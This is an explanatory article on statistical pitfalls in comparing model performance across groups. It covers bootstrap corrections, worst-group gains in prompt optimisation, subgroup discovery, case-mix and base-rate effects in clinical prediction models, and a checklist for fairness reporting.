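### Why the ordinary bootstrap does not help

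The corrected variance also needs an interval, and many evaluators would compute one with a bootstrap that redraws people within each group. The observed scores already vary around the true ones, and the redrawn scores vary around the observed ones by about as much. Subtracting the sampling variance once therefore removes only about half of the noise from the between-group variance in a bootstrap sample.

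Lum and colleagues work out the total. If a group of n people has a true accuracy of p, the variance of its redrawn score is:

2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n²

In every bootstrap sample, their double-corrected estimator subtracts the average of this quantity, using the redrawn scores in place of p. They tested it on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. The last three columns show how often a 95% interval contained the true variance.

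| True accuracy | Group sizes | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in every group | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| 80% in every group | 10 to 90 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| 10% to 90% | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| 10% to 90% | 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were truly equal, the ordinary bootstrap interval never contained the true disparity. A narrow interval around a disparity therefore doesn't rule out this bias, because the whole interval can be shifted away from the true value.

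The correction also changed the conclusion on real data. The researchers trained a model on American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and compared its sensitivity across five racial groups and eight age bands. The uncorrected intervals for the variance in sensitivity excluded zero for both race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included it. Some groups were tiny, with about 15 people in the oldest age band, so the data can't establish that sensitivity is equal either.

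### Comparing six groups with two runs

Another way to judge a gap is to compare it with the model's own randomness. That comparison fails if the two sides involve different numbers of draws, a problem *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) found in its own work. The study gave language models profiles of fictional job candidates, loan applicants and patients. Each profile came in six versions that differed only in the person's name, which suggested one of three racial groups and one of two genders.

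In an early draft, they divided the range of the six scores by the difference between two runs on an identical profile. The ratio was about 2.4, which they interpreted as substantial disparity. But six random draws usually span a wider range than two. For a bell curve, the expected range is 2.534 standard deviations with six draws and 1.128 with two, so a model that ignores the name entirely would have a ratio of about 2.25. Nearly all of the apparent disparity came from comparing six scores with two.

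Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model approves 10% of applicants at random, two runs disagree 18% of the time, and six runs include at least one disagreement 47% of the time. The ratio of these rates is 2.6 even though there is no disparity.

To correct for this, Morla and colleagues used repeated runs on the same profile to estimate how far apart six scores would be by chance, and compared the spread of the six observed scores with that estimate. Of their 40 sets of results, some of which shared data, 32 were above the noise level in the original comparison but only 10 in the corrected one. Even those 10 are weak evidence, because most come from a model that gives almost the same results on every run, which makes the noise level close to zero and the ratio of spread to noise unstable.

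They also tested whether the same names come out ahead from one profile to the next. They shuffled the six name labels within each profile and checked whether the group averages differed more in the real data than in the shuffled data. After a correction for multiple tests, 4 of 34 combinations of model, type of decision and style of prompt showed a consistent difference, all in hiring. The highest and lowest group averages were 1.4 to 2.7 points apart on a 100-point scale, which is too small to stand out in the range of scores for a single candidate. Names suggesting white men scored lowest in all four combinations. The researchers warn against reading much into that, because the test shows only that the labels matter and doesn't account for chance when the lowest of six groups is picked out afterwards.

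### Worst-group gains in prompt optimisation

Noise does more damage when a developer also picks the best of many versions of a system. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, studied this in prompt optimisation, where a program rewrites a language model's instructions, tries each version on labelled examples and keeps the best. Developers who want a prompt to work for every group often report its worst-group gain:

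Worst-group gain = lowest group score with the new prompt − lowest group score with the original prompt

The score for each group was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The main model was Gemma 3 12B, and it had three tasks. In CivilComments, the model judges whether an online comment is toxic, and the groups are eight identities that comments mention. In the multilingual task, it makes the same judgment in six languages. In MultiNLI, it judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and the groups are ten genres of text.

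Marchenko and Somov resampled the test examples 4,000 times to find out how large a gain chance would produce. In each resample, they subtracted each prompt's observed gain from its resampled gain, so that no prompt was better than the original on average, and recorded the largest remaining gain.

| | CivilComments | Multilingual toxicity | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared with the original | 36 | 20 | 33 |
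| Largest worst-group gain (points) | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Average largest gain by chance | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Exceeded by chance in 5% of resamples | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Probability of a gain this large by chance | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.014 |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts raised the worst-group score by less than the best of 36 useless prompts would on average. Most of the prompts made the model noticeably stricter or more lenient, which improved either sensitivity or specificity at the expense of the other. None significantly improved balanced accuracy over the whole test set, so there was no overall gain for the worst-group score to reflect.

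This trade-off can produce a misleading gain if the evaluator takes the minimum over smaller cells, such as non-toxic comments that mention Black people. One prompt raised accuracy in that cell by 22 points, but the share of toxic comments about Black people that were caught fell from 82% to 61%, so balanced accuracy for the group barely changed, from 67.7% to 67.9%.

### When the minimum moves to another group

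The worst-group gain can also hide an improvement. On the multilingual task, one optimised prompt had these results:

| Language | Original prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 72.1% | 78.2% |
| German | 77.7% | 74.5% |
| Arabic | 79.9% | 79.1% |
| Hindi | 81.9% | 85.7% |
| English | 92.1% | 93.9% |
| Russian | 97.2% | 96.0% |

Amharic, the worst language at the start, gained 6.1 points. German then became the lowest, so the worst-group gain was only 74.5 − 72.1 = 2.4 points, which is not significant. The worst-group gain can understate the gain of the group that started worst but never overstate it, because the new minimum can't be higher than that group's new score.

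The improvement in Amharic seems to be real for this model. Making the original prompt stricter would also catch more toxic comments, so the researchers compared the optimised prompt with eleven simple edits that changed only the original's strictness. At almost the same rate of false alarms (29% against 30%), the optimised prompt caught 85% of toxic Amharic comments and the best of the edits caught 76%. The German result is less clear. The drop of 3.2 points has a 95% interval of 0.2 to 6.2, and it isn't significant after a correction for testing six languages. Reporting only the Amharic gain would leave out a possible loss for German speakers, and reporting only the minimum would leave out most of the benefit.

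The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two prompts. A second prompt gained 5.5 points on Amharic and 3.4 on the minimum, so it looks worse than the first by one measure and better by the other.

### How the number of groups changes the result

On MultiNLI, the best gain was larger than chance would explain, and the same genre stayed worst under every prompt. To test the effect of the grouping itself, Marchenko and Somov kept the same examples and model answers but divided the examples into random groups instead of genres. With all the examples in one group, 17 of the 22 optimised prompts had a significant gain, but none did with ten random groups. The average gain was the same, but each group contained a tenth of the data, so the intervals were about three times as wide. A null result for the worst of ten groups may therefore be due more to the size of the test set than to the prompts.

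Which group came last also varied much more on CivilComments than on the other two tasks. For a typical prompt, the group that came last in the full test set came last in only 47% of resamples, compared with more than 90% on the other tasks. The downward bias of the minimum was also largest on CivilComments, as expected from the theory, at 1.3 points compared with about 0.1 points on the other tasks.

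Four optimised prompts, two on Amharic and two on MultiNLI, significantly improved results for the initially worst group. The researchers tried all four on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, which were about as accurate as Gemma with the original prompt. None of the gains carried over to either model, and the two MultiNLI prompts did significant harm on at least one of them. A gain due to chance would tend to shrink towards zero on a new model rather than become a loss, so optimisation had probably fitted the prompts to Gemma's particular mistakes.

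Marchenko and Somov propose seven checks for a reported worst-group gain:

1. Calculate the gain over the whole test set, without groups.
2. Repeat the comparison with random groups.
3. Compare the best gain with what chance would give the best of the same number of prompts.
4. Report how often the worst group stays worst when the data are resampled.
5. Report the number of groups and the width of the intervals.
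6. Report the gain for the group that was worst at the start.
7. Try the prompt on another model.

The first six checks need only predictions the evaluator already has, and the last cost less than $2.50 per task. All but the last apply just as well to a hospital comparing several versions of a risk model. They may matter even more there, because every group in this study had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and groups of patients rarely do. Intuition is a poor substitute for these checks. The researchers wrote down 18 predictions about the results before collecting the data for their follow-up studies, and only five held fully.

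### Alternatives to the minimum

Several other measures also focus on people for whom a model performs poorly. In the table, s₍₁₎ is the lowest group score, s₍₂₎ the next lowest, and so on.

| Measure | Formula | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the worst quarter | (s₍₁₎ + … + s₍ₘ₎) / m, where m is K/4 rounded down, or 1 if that is larger | Still biased, and the same as the minimum with fewer than eight groups |
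| Group fixed in advance | The score of a group g₀ that the evaluator named before testing | Misses failures in other groups |
| Separate sample | The score in sample B of the group that scored lowest in sample A | Needs more data |
| Worst subpopulation of a given size | The average expected error over the worst share α of people | Needs a good model of the errors |

Averaging the worst quarter of groups reduces the noise only a little. With eight equally good groups, the lowest score is on average 1.42 standard errors too low, and the mean of the lowest two is still 1.14 too low. On CivilComments, Marchenko and Somov took differences between prompts that were clear in one half of the test set and checked whether they had the same sign in the other half. The sign matched for 60% of the differences in the minimum, 69% in the worst-quarter mean and 89% in the average over all groups.

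They also tried a smoother version of the minimum, called a softmin, which gives every group some weight but more to those with low scores:

Softmin = −t × log[(1/K) × Σ exp(−sₖ/t)]

The smaller t is, the closer the result is to the minimum. With t = 0.1, 87% to 89% of the differences replicated. However, the smoothed measures ranked the prompts almost exactly as the plain average did, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. They were steadier mainly because they mostly no longer reflected the worst group's performance, so smoothing is not a full remedy. Shrinking each group's estimate has a similar drawback, because it can hide a group that really is failing.

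Choosing a group before seeing the results avoids selecting it for its low score, so an ordinary confidence interval applies. This works best when earlier evidence points to one group. For example, the researchers had named Amharic as the likely worst language before they collected the data. Reported alone, the score for a preselected group can miss poor performance in other groups, as the German results show.

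If nobody knows which group to worry about, the evaluator can pick the lowest-scoring group in one sample and score it in another. Suppose again that the model is 80% accurate for all six groups, with 50 people from each group in each half of the data. The lowest score in the first half will be about 0.73 on average, but the same group's score in the second half will average 0.80. Splitting the data raises the standard error for that group from 0.04 to 0.057. Keeping the full test set and collecting new cases only from the lowest-scoring group is often cheaper. The new score is a fair estimate for that group, though another group may still be worse.

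Splitting the data isn't always worthwhile. *Valuing Winners* (2026) simulates experiments that pick the best of several options, where the same problem is called the "winner's curse" because the winner tends to look better than it is. The bias was largest with small samples, noisy results and near-ties. When one option was clearly ahead, the uncorrected estimate was often the most accurate, because there was little bias to remove and both corrections and sample splitting added noise. Some resampling corrections also overshot in near-ties. By the same reasoning, a group that is 20 points behind in a large test set needs no elaborate correction, but a group that is three points behind in a small test set needs fresh data.

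### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Li and colleagues measure worst-group performance without using fixed groups. The evaluator chooses a set of attributes Z, such as age, race and medical history, and a minimum share α of the population. The measure is the model's average error in the worst subpopulation that these attributes can define and that makes up at least that share.

It would be a mistake to calculate this from the worst individual results. If a model is right for 80% of people, the worst 20% of cases are simply all its mistakes, so their accuracy is zero however fair the model is. The method therefore uses μ(Z), the expected error for people with given attributes:

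1. Split the test data in half.
2. On one half, train a second model to predict the size of the error from the attributes.
3. On the other half, average the predicted errors over the share α of people for whom they are highest.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

The measure is the minimum of η + E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)] / α over all η. The η that gives this minimum is the cut-off between the worst share and everyone else. Financial analysts use the same formula to measure the risk of large losses.

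An evaluator can base α on the size of the smallest group that matters. In a dataset of 4,788 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, Li and colleagues wanted to predict the right dose well for patients aged 50 or over of every race. The smallest of these groups made up 5% of the data, so they set α to 5%. In the worst 5%, the squared error of every model they tried was about six times the average. A simple linear model did about as well there as the more complex ones, which is a good reason to prefer it. An evaluator can also set the largest acceptable error and find the smallest α at which the model still meets it.

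The measure helped to predict performance on later data in a test where models identified land use from satellite images. Four models had similar accuracy on images from 2002 to 2013. One had the lowest average loss (a measure of error), but another did much better in the worst subpopulations. On images from 2016 to 2018, the second model got 56% correct overall and 38% in Africa, compared with 51% and 31% for the model with the lowest average loss. This is only one dataset, but choosing by average loss would have meant picking a less accurate model.

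The method's main weakness is its reliance on a model of the errors. If that model misses a real pattern, the worst subpopulation will seem better off than it is. The researchers' bounds on the estimation error also grow in proportion to 1/α, so the method is least reliable for very small minorities. Li and colleagues add that it can be too cautious, since the worst 5% may be a mixture of people who have little in common and whom no hospital would ever see as a group. The method also doesn't describe the people in the worst subpopulation, and a doctor needs that description to know which patients to watch.

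### Searching the data for failing groups

Software can search for such descriptions automatically. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) proposed one method for medical models in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*. Neher and Wolfson (2026) proposed another, the unfairness tree, in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*. The tree repeatedly divides patients in two wherever the model's calibration differs most.

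To decide whether to split on age, for example, the program sorts patients from youngest to oldest and keeps running totals of the share of all deaths and the share of all predicted deaths. If the model is equally well calibrated at every age, the two totals rise together. The program measures the largest difference between them and shuffles the data 500 times to see how large a difference chance would produce. It does this for every characteristic, splits on the one with the strongest evidence, and repeats the process within each part. It stops when no characteristic passes a significance test adjusted for the number of characteristics tested.

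In simulations with 1,000 patients and no real differences in calibration, the program found a split in 4.8% of datasets, close to the intended 5%. With large differences, it found one in up to 94%. Neher and Wolfson then applied it to six models that predict death within 30 days, using data from 30,510 heart attack patients. The models had similar AUCs, from about 0.78 to 0.82, and were generally well calibrated overall. But the tree showed that one model substantially underestimated risk for 5,013 patients outside the United States who had a long delay before treatment and no earlier cardiovascular disease, a group few evaluators would have thought to name in advance.

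The researchers searched for groups in 60% of the data and checked them in a separate 20%. The estimates from the two parts were highly correlated, especially after the researchers dropped groups of fewer than 50 patients. They still describe the gaps as exploratory, because a group selected for its large gap will usually have a smaller gap in new data. The 5% error rate is the chance of finding any group when none exists, and it doesn't measure how accurate the estimated gaps are.

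Statistical corrections for the winner's curse exist, but they are incomplete. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) analyses a correction for clinical trials that search for the patients who benefit most from a treatment. The correction removes most of the bias, but the remaining bias can be about as large as the standard error. Its guarantee covers only the group that the search found, which may differ from the group that truly responds differently. For a model evaluation, results on fresh cases from the discovered group are easier to interpret than a corrected estimate.

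A ranking of many groups can be unreliable even when the groups are named in advance rather than found by a search. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* ranks 158 such groups of intensive-care patients by an index that combines their death rate with the difference between two models' AUCs. The rank correlation between this index in one part of the data and the AUC difference in another was 0.03, which is almost no agreement. Some of the mismatch arises because the index includes the death rate and the AUC difference does not, so the correlation doesn't purely measure how well the ranking replicates, but it still gives little reason to trust the order of the groups.

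The top group in that ranking was heart patients aged 80 or over. It had 581 members, too few to meet the study's own standard of precision, and none of the groups that combined three attributes had enough. The only group with both a clear difference and enough patients was all 3,386 heart patients. An evaluator with money to test one more group would learn more by testing heart patients of all ages than by testing the top-ranked group.

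## What a gap between groups does and does not show

A gap too large to be noise can have several causes. The model may be worse for the lower-scoring group, or the people in that group may be harder to rank, have a different rate of disease or have less reliable records. The cause determines what would help. More training data can improve a model that has learned too little about a group, but it can't correct a score that is low because doctors recorded the wrong diagnoses.

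| Cause of the gap | How it usually shows itself |
|---|---|
| The model is worse for the group | Poor calibration in the group, or an AUC below what the predicted risks imply |
| Different case mix | A different AUC, although calibration is good |
| Different base rate | A different positive predictive value, although sensitivity and specificity are similar |
| Noisier labels | A score that improves when experts recheck the labels |
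| Selective testing | Known outcomes for only some of the group, often an unusual part of it |
| Different definition of the outcome | A gap that shrinks, grows or reverses under another definition |

These signs are only clues, because several causes can act at once. For instance, sites with very different disease rates may also differ in case mix, according to the reporting guidance in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*.

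### How similar risks lower the AUC

Suppose a model predicts the right risk of illness for everyone in two groups. In group A, half the people have a risk of 5% and half have a risk of 55%. In group B, half have a risk of 25% and half have a risk of 35%. The average risk is 30% in both groups, so 300 of every 1,000 people in each fall ill.

The model ranks a pair correctly if the ill person comes from the high-risk half and the healthy person from the low-risk half. If both come from the same half, they tie.

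| Pairs of an ill and a healthy person | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right order | 275 × 475 = 130,625 | 175 × 375 = 65,625 |
| Tied | 73,750 | 103,750 |
| Wrong order | 25 × 225 = 5,625 | 125 × 325 = 40,625 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.56 |

For two equal halves with risks p and q, where q is higher and m is their average, the AUC is ½ + (q − p) / (8m(1 − m)). It falls towards 0.5 as the two risks approach each other. No model with the same information could do better for group B.

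Error rates differ too. If doctors treat everyone with a risk above 30%, they treat 92% of the people in group A who would fall ill, but only 58% of those in group B. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality, and argues that such differences reveal more about the shapes of the risk distributions than about the quality of the decisions.

The effect can be large in real data. *Full BLOOD count TRends for colorectal cAnCer deteCtion (BLOODTRACC)* tested models for detecting bowel cancer from repeated blood tests. Among men, the AUC was 0.54 to 0.63 within age bands, but about 0.75 when the researchers grouped men by how long their repeat tests had spanned, for spans of up to two and a half years. Bowel cancer is much more common in older people, so comparing only men of similar age probably removes much of the difference in risk between them.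 But the models also increasingly underestimated risk at older ages, so case mix may not explain the whole gap.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026), the AUC fell from 0.928 to 0.868 across age bands as the share of positive cases rose from 27% to 60%. The researchers note that this pattern is consistent with a difference in case mix but doesn't prove it.

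### How the base rate changes the positive predictive value

Suppose a test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups, but the disease is four times as common in one of them.

| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 20% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 160 | 40 |
| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 89.5% |

The test detects the disease equally well in both groups, but an alarm is less than half as likely to be correct in the second group. Accuracy is slightly higher in that group, so which group appears worse off depends on whether we compare accuracy or the share of alarms that are correct.

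Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, found a similar conflict in real intensive-care records. They compared how well a standard severity score, APACHE IV, predicted deaths among Black and White patients. They attributed the entire difference in accuracy to the groups' different death rates, and found that accuracy would be lower for Black patients if the death rates were equal. The AUC was noticeably higher for Black patients, even though the score's predicted risks were badly calibrated for them and not for White patients. About 10% of the patients were Black and about 10% of all patients died, so they treat the result only as an illustration.

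### Which measures should stay the same

Whether the AUC or calibration should stay stable depends partly on the direction of cause and effect. In prognosis, a patient's characteristics, such as age and cholesterol, help to cause a later outcome. If a specialist hospital sees older patients than a family doctor does, but patients of the same age and cholesterol have the same risk in both places, calibration stays stable and the AUC changes. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms. If the disease is more common at the hospital but produces the same symptoms, the AUC stays stable and calibration changes.

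van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves both results and tests one of them on 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. As predicted, the AUC changed more for prognostic models. The variance of its relative change was 8.2 times as large as for diagnostic models, with a 95% interval of 3.4 to 15.1. However, only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models, and the data included no calibration figures. Many real models also mix the two directions, since a diagnostic model may use age as well as symptoms.

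Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to groups in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They use causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects, to describe how the groups might differ. They then work out what to expect from a model that predicts as well as its inputs allow.

| Setting | What differs between groups | Is calibration equal? | Are sensitivity and specificity equal? |
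|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of patients, but not the risk for a given kind of patient | Yes | Not in general |
| Outcome shift | The risk for patients with the same inputs | If the model knows the group | Not in general |
| Label shift | How common the disease is, but not how it appears | If the model knows the group | If the model does not know the group |
| Presentation shift | How the disease appears in the inputs | If the model knows the group | Not in general |

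The similar-risks example is a covariate shift, and the base-rates example is a label shift. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, could cause a presentation shift. One study found they missed dangerously low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in White patients.

Label shift creates a trade-off between correct risks and equal sensitivity. A model that takes group as an input can use each group's own disease rate, which makes its risks correct, but a fixed threshold will then detect different shares of the ill people in each group. Without that input, the model has equal sensitivity, but its risks will be too high for one group and too low for the other.

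The best possible model does not guarantee equal average performance in any of these settings. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that equal scores are an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately reflect real disparities, such as differences in health caused by unequal living conditions. Equal scores can even conceal a failure, since a model with an AUC of 0.56 in both group A and group B would look fair but leave most of the available information about group A unused. Pfohl and colleagues assume that accurate predictions are good for every group, which depends on what people do with them.

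### Reweighting everyone to match one group

Pfohl and colleagues also propose a way to check whether a known difference between groups explains a gap:

1. Choose a control variable, such as age.
2. Estimate each person's probability of belonging to the group, given that variable.
3. Calculate the model's score over the whole population, weighting each person by that probability.
4. Subtract this weighted score from the group's own score.

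Suppose a model is 90% accurate for younger people and 75% accurate for older people. Half the population is older, so overall accuracy is 82.5%. In one group, 80% of people are older and accuracy is 77%. Reweighting the whole population to match that group's age mix gives 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 75% = 78%. The difference in age mix accounts for 4.5 points of the 5.5-point gap and leaves one point unexplained. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) notes that economists use a related method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to study income gaps.

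The right control variable depends on the causal graph. For a model that isn't given the group, controlling for the model's inputs explains the gap under covariate shift, and controlling for the true outcome explains it under label shift. If the model is the best possible for every group, controlling for its risk score is enough to explain it in all four settings.

Pfohl and colleagues simulated 70,000 people for each setting, and the check generally gave the expected answers. They then used census records from California to predict who earned more than $50,000 and who had public health insurance. The inputs explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups for income, but generally not for insurance, where adding a person's group to the inputs improved predictions for nearly every group. Nobody knows the true causal graph behind these data, so the results show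 which explanations fit but don't prove any of them.

The check can also hide a flaw in the model. In the example, accuracy may be only 75% for older people because the training data contained too few of them. Controlling for age would still statistically account for most of the gap, although better training might remove it.

Reweighting also needs comparable people outside the group. De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues tested a similar method for the AUC in simulations (*Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*). The method was unbiased only when every kind of patient in the target population also appeared in the test data, and when the model behind the weights allowed for non-linear effects. If the group can be predicted almost perfectly from the inputs, hardly anyone outside it is comparable, and controlling for the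 inputs will seem to explain a gap whatever its cause.

### When selective testing defeats the check

Reweighting can correct only for differences that the data contain. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, ill people entered the dataset with a probability of 50% in one group and 25% in the other. For healthy people, the probability was 80% in both. If the true risk is 20% in each group, the disease rates in the dataset will be:

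- First group: 0.20 × 0.50 / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 13.5%
- Second group: 0.20 × 0.25 / (0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 7.2%

A model that fits these data perfectly will underestimate risk in both groups, and by much more in the second. On test data selected in the same way, it will look well calibrated in both groups. Reweighting those data cannot reveal the error, so the evaluator needs outside information about who got tested. Selection is less harmful when it depends only on the model's inputs, because the best possible model then still gives the right risks in the full population.

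In lung-cancer screening, it is hard to tell what a gap between groups shows. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025) used scans from an American trial that admitted only people who had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 30 years. Women and Black Americans are less likely to meet such a threshold, so the women and Black participants in the trial may not be typical of those at risk. One model, Sybil, had an AUC of 0.88 for women and 0.81 for men. At 90% specificity, another model, Venkadesh21, had a sensitivity of 0.39 for Black participants and 0.69 for White participants.

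The clinical risk factors available to Gaur and colleagues did not explain either gap. This makes it more likely that the models cause the gaps, but factors that the trial didn't record could still explain them. The sensitivity for Black participants also comes from only 28 scans with cancer, and its 95% interval runs from 0.23 to 0.59.

### Noisy labels and different definitions

Errors in the test labels can make a model look worse than it is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people in a group are ill and a model identifies all of them and no one else, but doctors missed the disease in 50. The model's positive predictive value will appear to be 75% and its AUC 0.97, although both are really perfect.

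Errors in the training labels can make the model itself worse. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers relabelled 25% of one group's positive training images as negative. When a model could not easily tell the groups apart, performance did not fall significantly, probably because the model learned the correct pattern from the other group. The more easily the model could tell them apart, the more performance fell for the mislabelled group.

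If the same error affects both training and test labels, performance measures may not reveal it. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, describe a widely used algorithm that predicted patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for their need for care. It gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients, and its overall performance measures did not reveal the problem.

Even careful doctors may use different definitions of a disease. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained copy of the updated Epic model, whose performance also varies between health systems. The study applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital encounters. The model had been trained on Sepsis-3, which is common in research. The other two definitions were SEP-1, the basis for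 American hospital quality reporting, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which is meant for public health surveillance.

| | Adult Sepsis Event | SEP-1 | Sepsis-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 2.0% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| AUC, all encounters | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| AUC, direct admissions | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| AUC, admissions after planned surgery | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The choice of sepsis definition can reverse a gap between groups. The model's AUC was lower for surgical patients than for direct admissions under the Adult Sepsis Event definition, but higher under SEP-1. Anyone reporting that the model works worse for surgical patients therefore has to state which definition they used.

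Dutta and colleagues also measured how well each prediction identified patients who would meet the Sepsis-3 definition within eight hours. The AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute the lower AUCs to "risk compression". Patients in emergency departments have everything from sprained ankles to organ failure, while nearly everyone in intensive care is at high risk, so the patients there are harder to rank. This is plausible, but the three AUCs alone can't show whether the model also performs worse than it should in intensive care.

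### The model-based c-statistic

One way to find out is to calculate the AUC that a model would have in a group if all its predicted risks were correct. Statisticians call this the model-based c-statistic. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, describe how to calculate it:

1. Take the model's predicted risk for each person in the group.
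2. Draw an artificial outcome for each person, so that someone with a predicted risk of 30% falls ill with a probability of 30%.
3. Calculate the AUC with these artificial outcomes.
4. Repeat at least 100 times and average the results.

The method uses no real outcomes, so the result depends only on how widely the predicted risks are spread. If the observed AUC in a group is about the same as the model-based AUC, case mix can account for the observed value. If the observed AUC is clearly lower, the model is failing in that group. In the earlier example, the observed and model-based values are both 0.80 in group A and both 0.56 in group B.

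Nieboer and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury from age, movement and pupil reaction. Its AUC was 0.71 in the trial that supplied the training data. They then tested it on 14 other studies, including these four:

| Study | Observed AUC | Model-based AUC | Change due to case mix | Change due to the model's fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
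| HIT I | 0.72 | 0.77 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| HIT II | 0.69 | 0.77 | +0.06 | −0.08 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | +0.02 | +0.12 |

The last two columns divide the difference between 0.71 and the observed AUC into two parts. SLIN and HIT II had almost the same observed AUC for different reasons. In SLIN, the patients were more alike than in the original trial, and the model did about as well as it could. In HIT II, the patients' risks varied more, so the AUC should have risen to 0.77. The AUC in HIT I was also lower than the model's predictions implied, although it would have looked like a success because it was slightly higher than in the original trial. These differences include sampling noise, and the original AUC alone has a 95% interval of 0.67 to 0.74.

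The sepsis model's scores are not probabilities, so the researchers would have to convert them into calibrated risks before applying this to the model.

The method has a limitation similar to that of reweighting. If a model lacks useful information about a group and gives everyone in it the average risk, the observed and model-based AUCs will both be 0.5. The result will look like a difference in case mix, even if a better model could easily distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk people in the group. Testing additional predictors, or a model trained for that group, could reveal the problem.

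Observed AUCs are noisy at small sites. van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, adjust the predicted risks for each site's calibration, which they estimate partly from the other sites' data. In simulations of 40 centres with 200 patients each, this reduced the typical error in a centre's AUC from 0.047 to 0.028. Like other forms of shrinkage, the method can hide exceptions. It overestimated the AUC of the centre with the lowest true value, 0.664, by 0.051 on average.

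### Why the raw score stays in the report

Explaining a gap does not make the model more useful to the people affected. Even if risk compression fully explains the AUC of 0.76 in intensive care, doctors there still have a model that ranks their patients less well. In the base-rate example, seven in ten alarms are false in the group where the disease is rarer, and nurses have to respond to all of them. Knowing the cause helps the hospital choose a remedy, such as a different threshold, a new laboratory test that separates patients with similar risks, or not using the model on that ward.

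Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend reporting their adjusted comparisons alongside the ordinary results by group, since either can show something that is not visible in the other. In HIT II, for example, the raw AUC was only 0.02 below the original, but it was 0.08 below the model-based value.

Adjusted figures also depend on choices that may be wrong. Roy and colleagues tested a tool that diagnoses the causes of gaps, using artificial data in which the causes were known. It was right in all 144 cases when they gave it the correct variables. With the wrong variables, it identified none of the 48 gaps that came from the model and gave no warning.

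A correct adjustment can still hide a gap that a hospital needs to know about. Suppose patients from one group arrive more seriously ill because they have had less access to care, and the model works less well for very ill patients. Controlling for severity would remove the gap from the adjusted results, but these patients would still get worse predictions.

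## What a report should contain, and what current reports leave out

A hospital can judge a model only if it knows how many people each score comes from, which sites those people attended and how the evaluator combined the results. A report can give most of this in two short tables and a paragraph on methods.

### The checklist

| Item | What to state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Question and weights | Whom the average describes, and how much each person, group and site counts | The three-site model scores 91.8% or 80% depending on the weights |
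| Groups | The groups chosen before testing, and any added later | A group picked for its low score usually looks worse than it is |
| Numbers | Cases and positive cases in each group and at each site, including people whose group is unknown | A large group may contain too few ill people to measure sensitivity |
| Exclusions | Cases that the software or the evaluator rejected, by group | Dropping hard cases raises the score |
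| Scores | Each score with its threshold and a 95% interval that allows for clustering | Readers can't otherwise tell a real gap from noise |
| Averages | Pooled score, macro-average and within-site AUC side by side | Each can hide something that another shows |
| Variation | τ and the prediction interval | A new hospital needs the likely range, not the average |
| Worst group | Its score, the number of groups compared, and how often it stays last when the data are resampled | The lowest of many noisy scores is usually too low |
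| Data split | Whether any test site supplied training data, and which choices used the test data | A model often does better at hospitals it has trained on |

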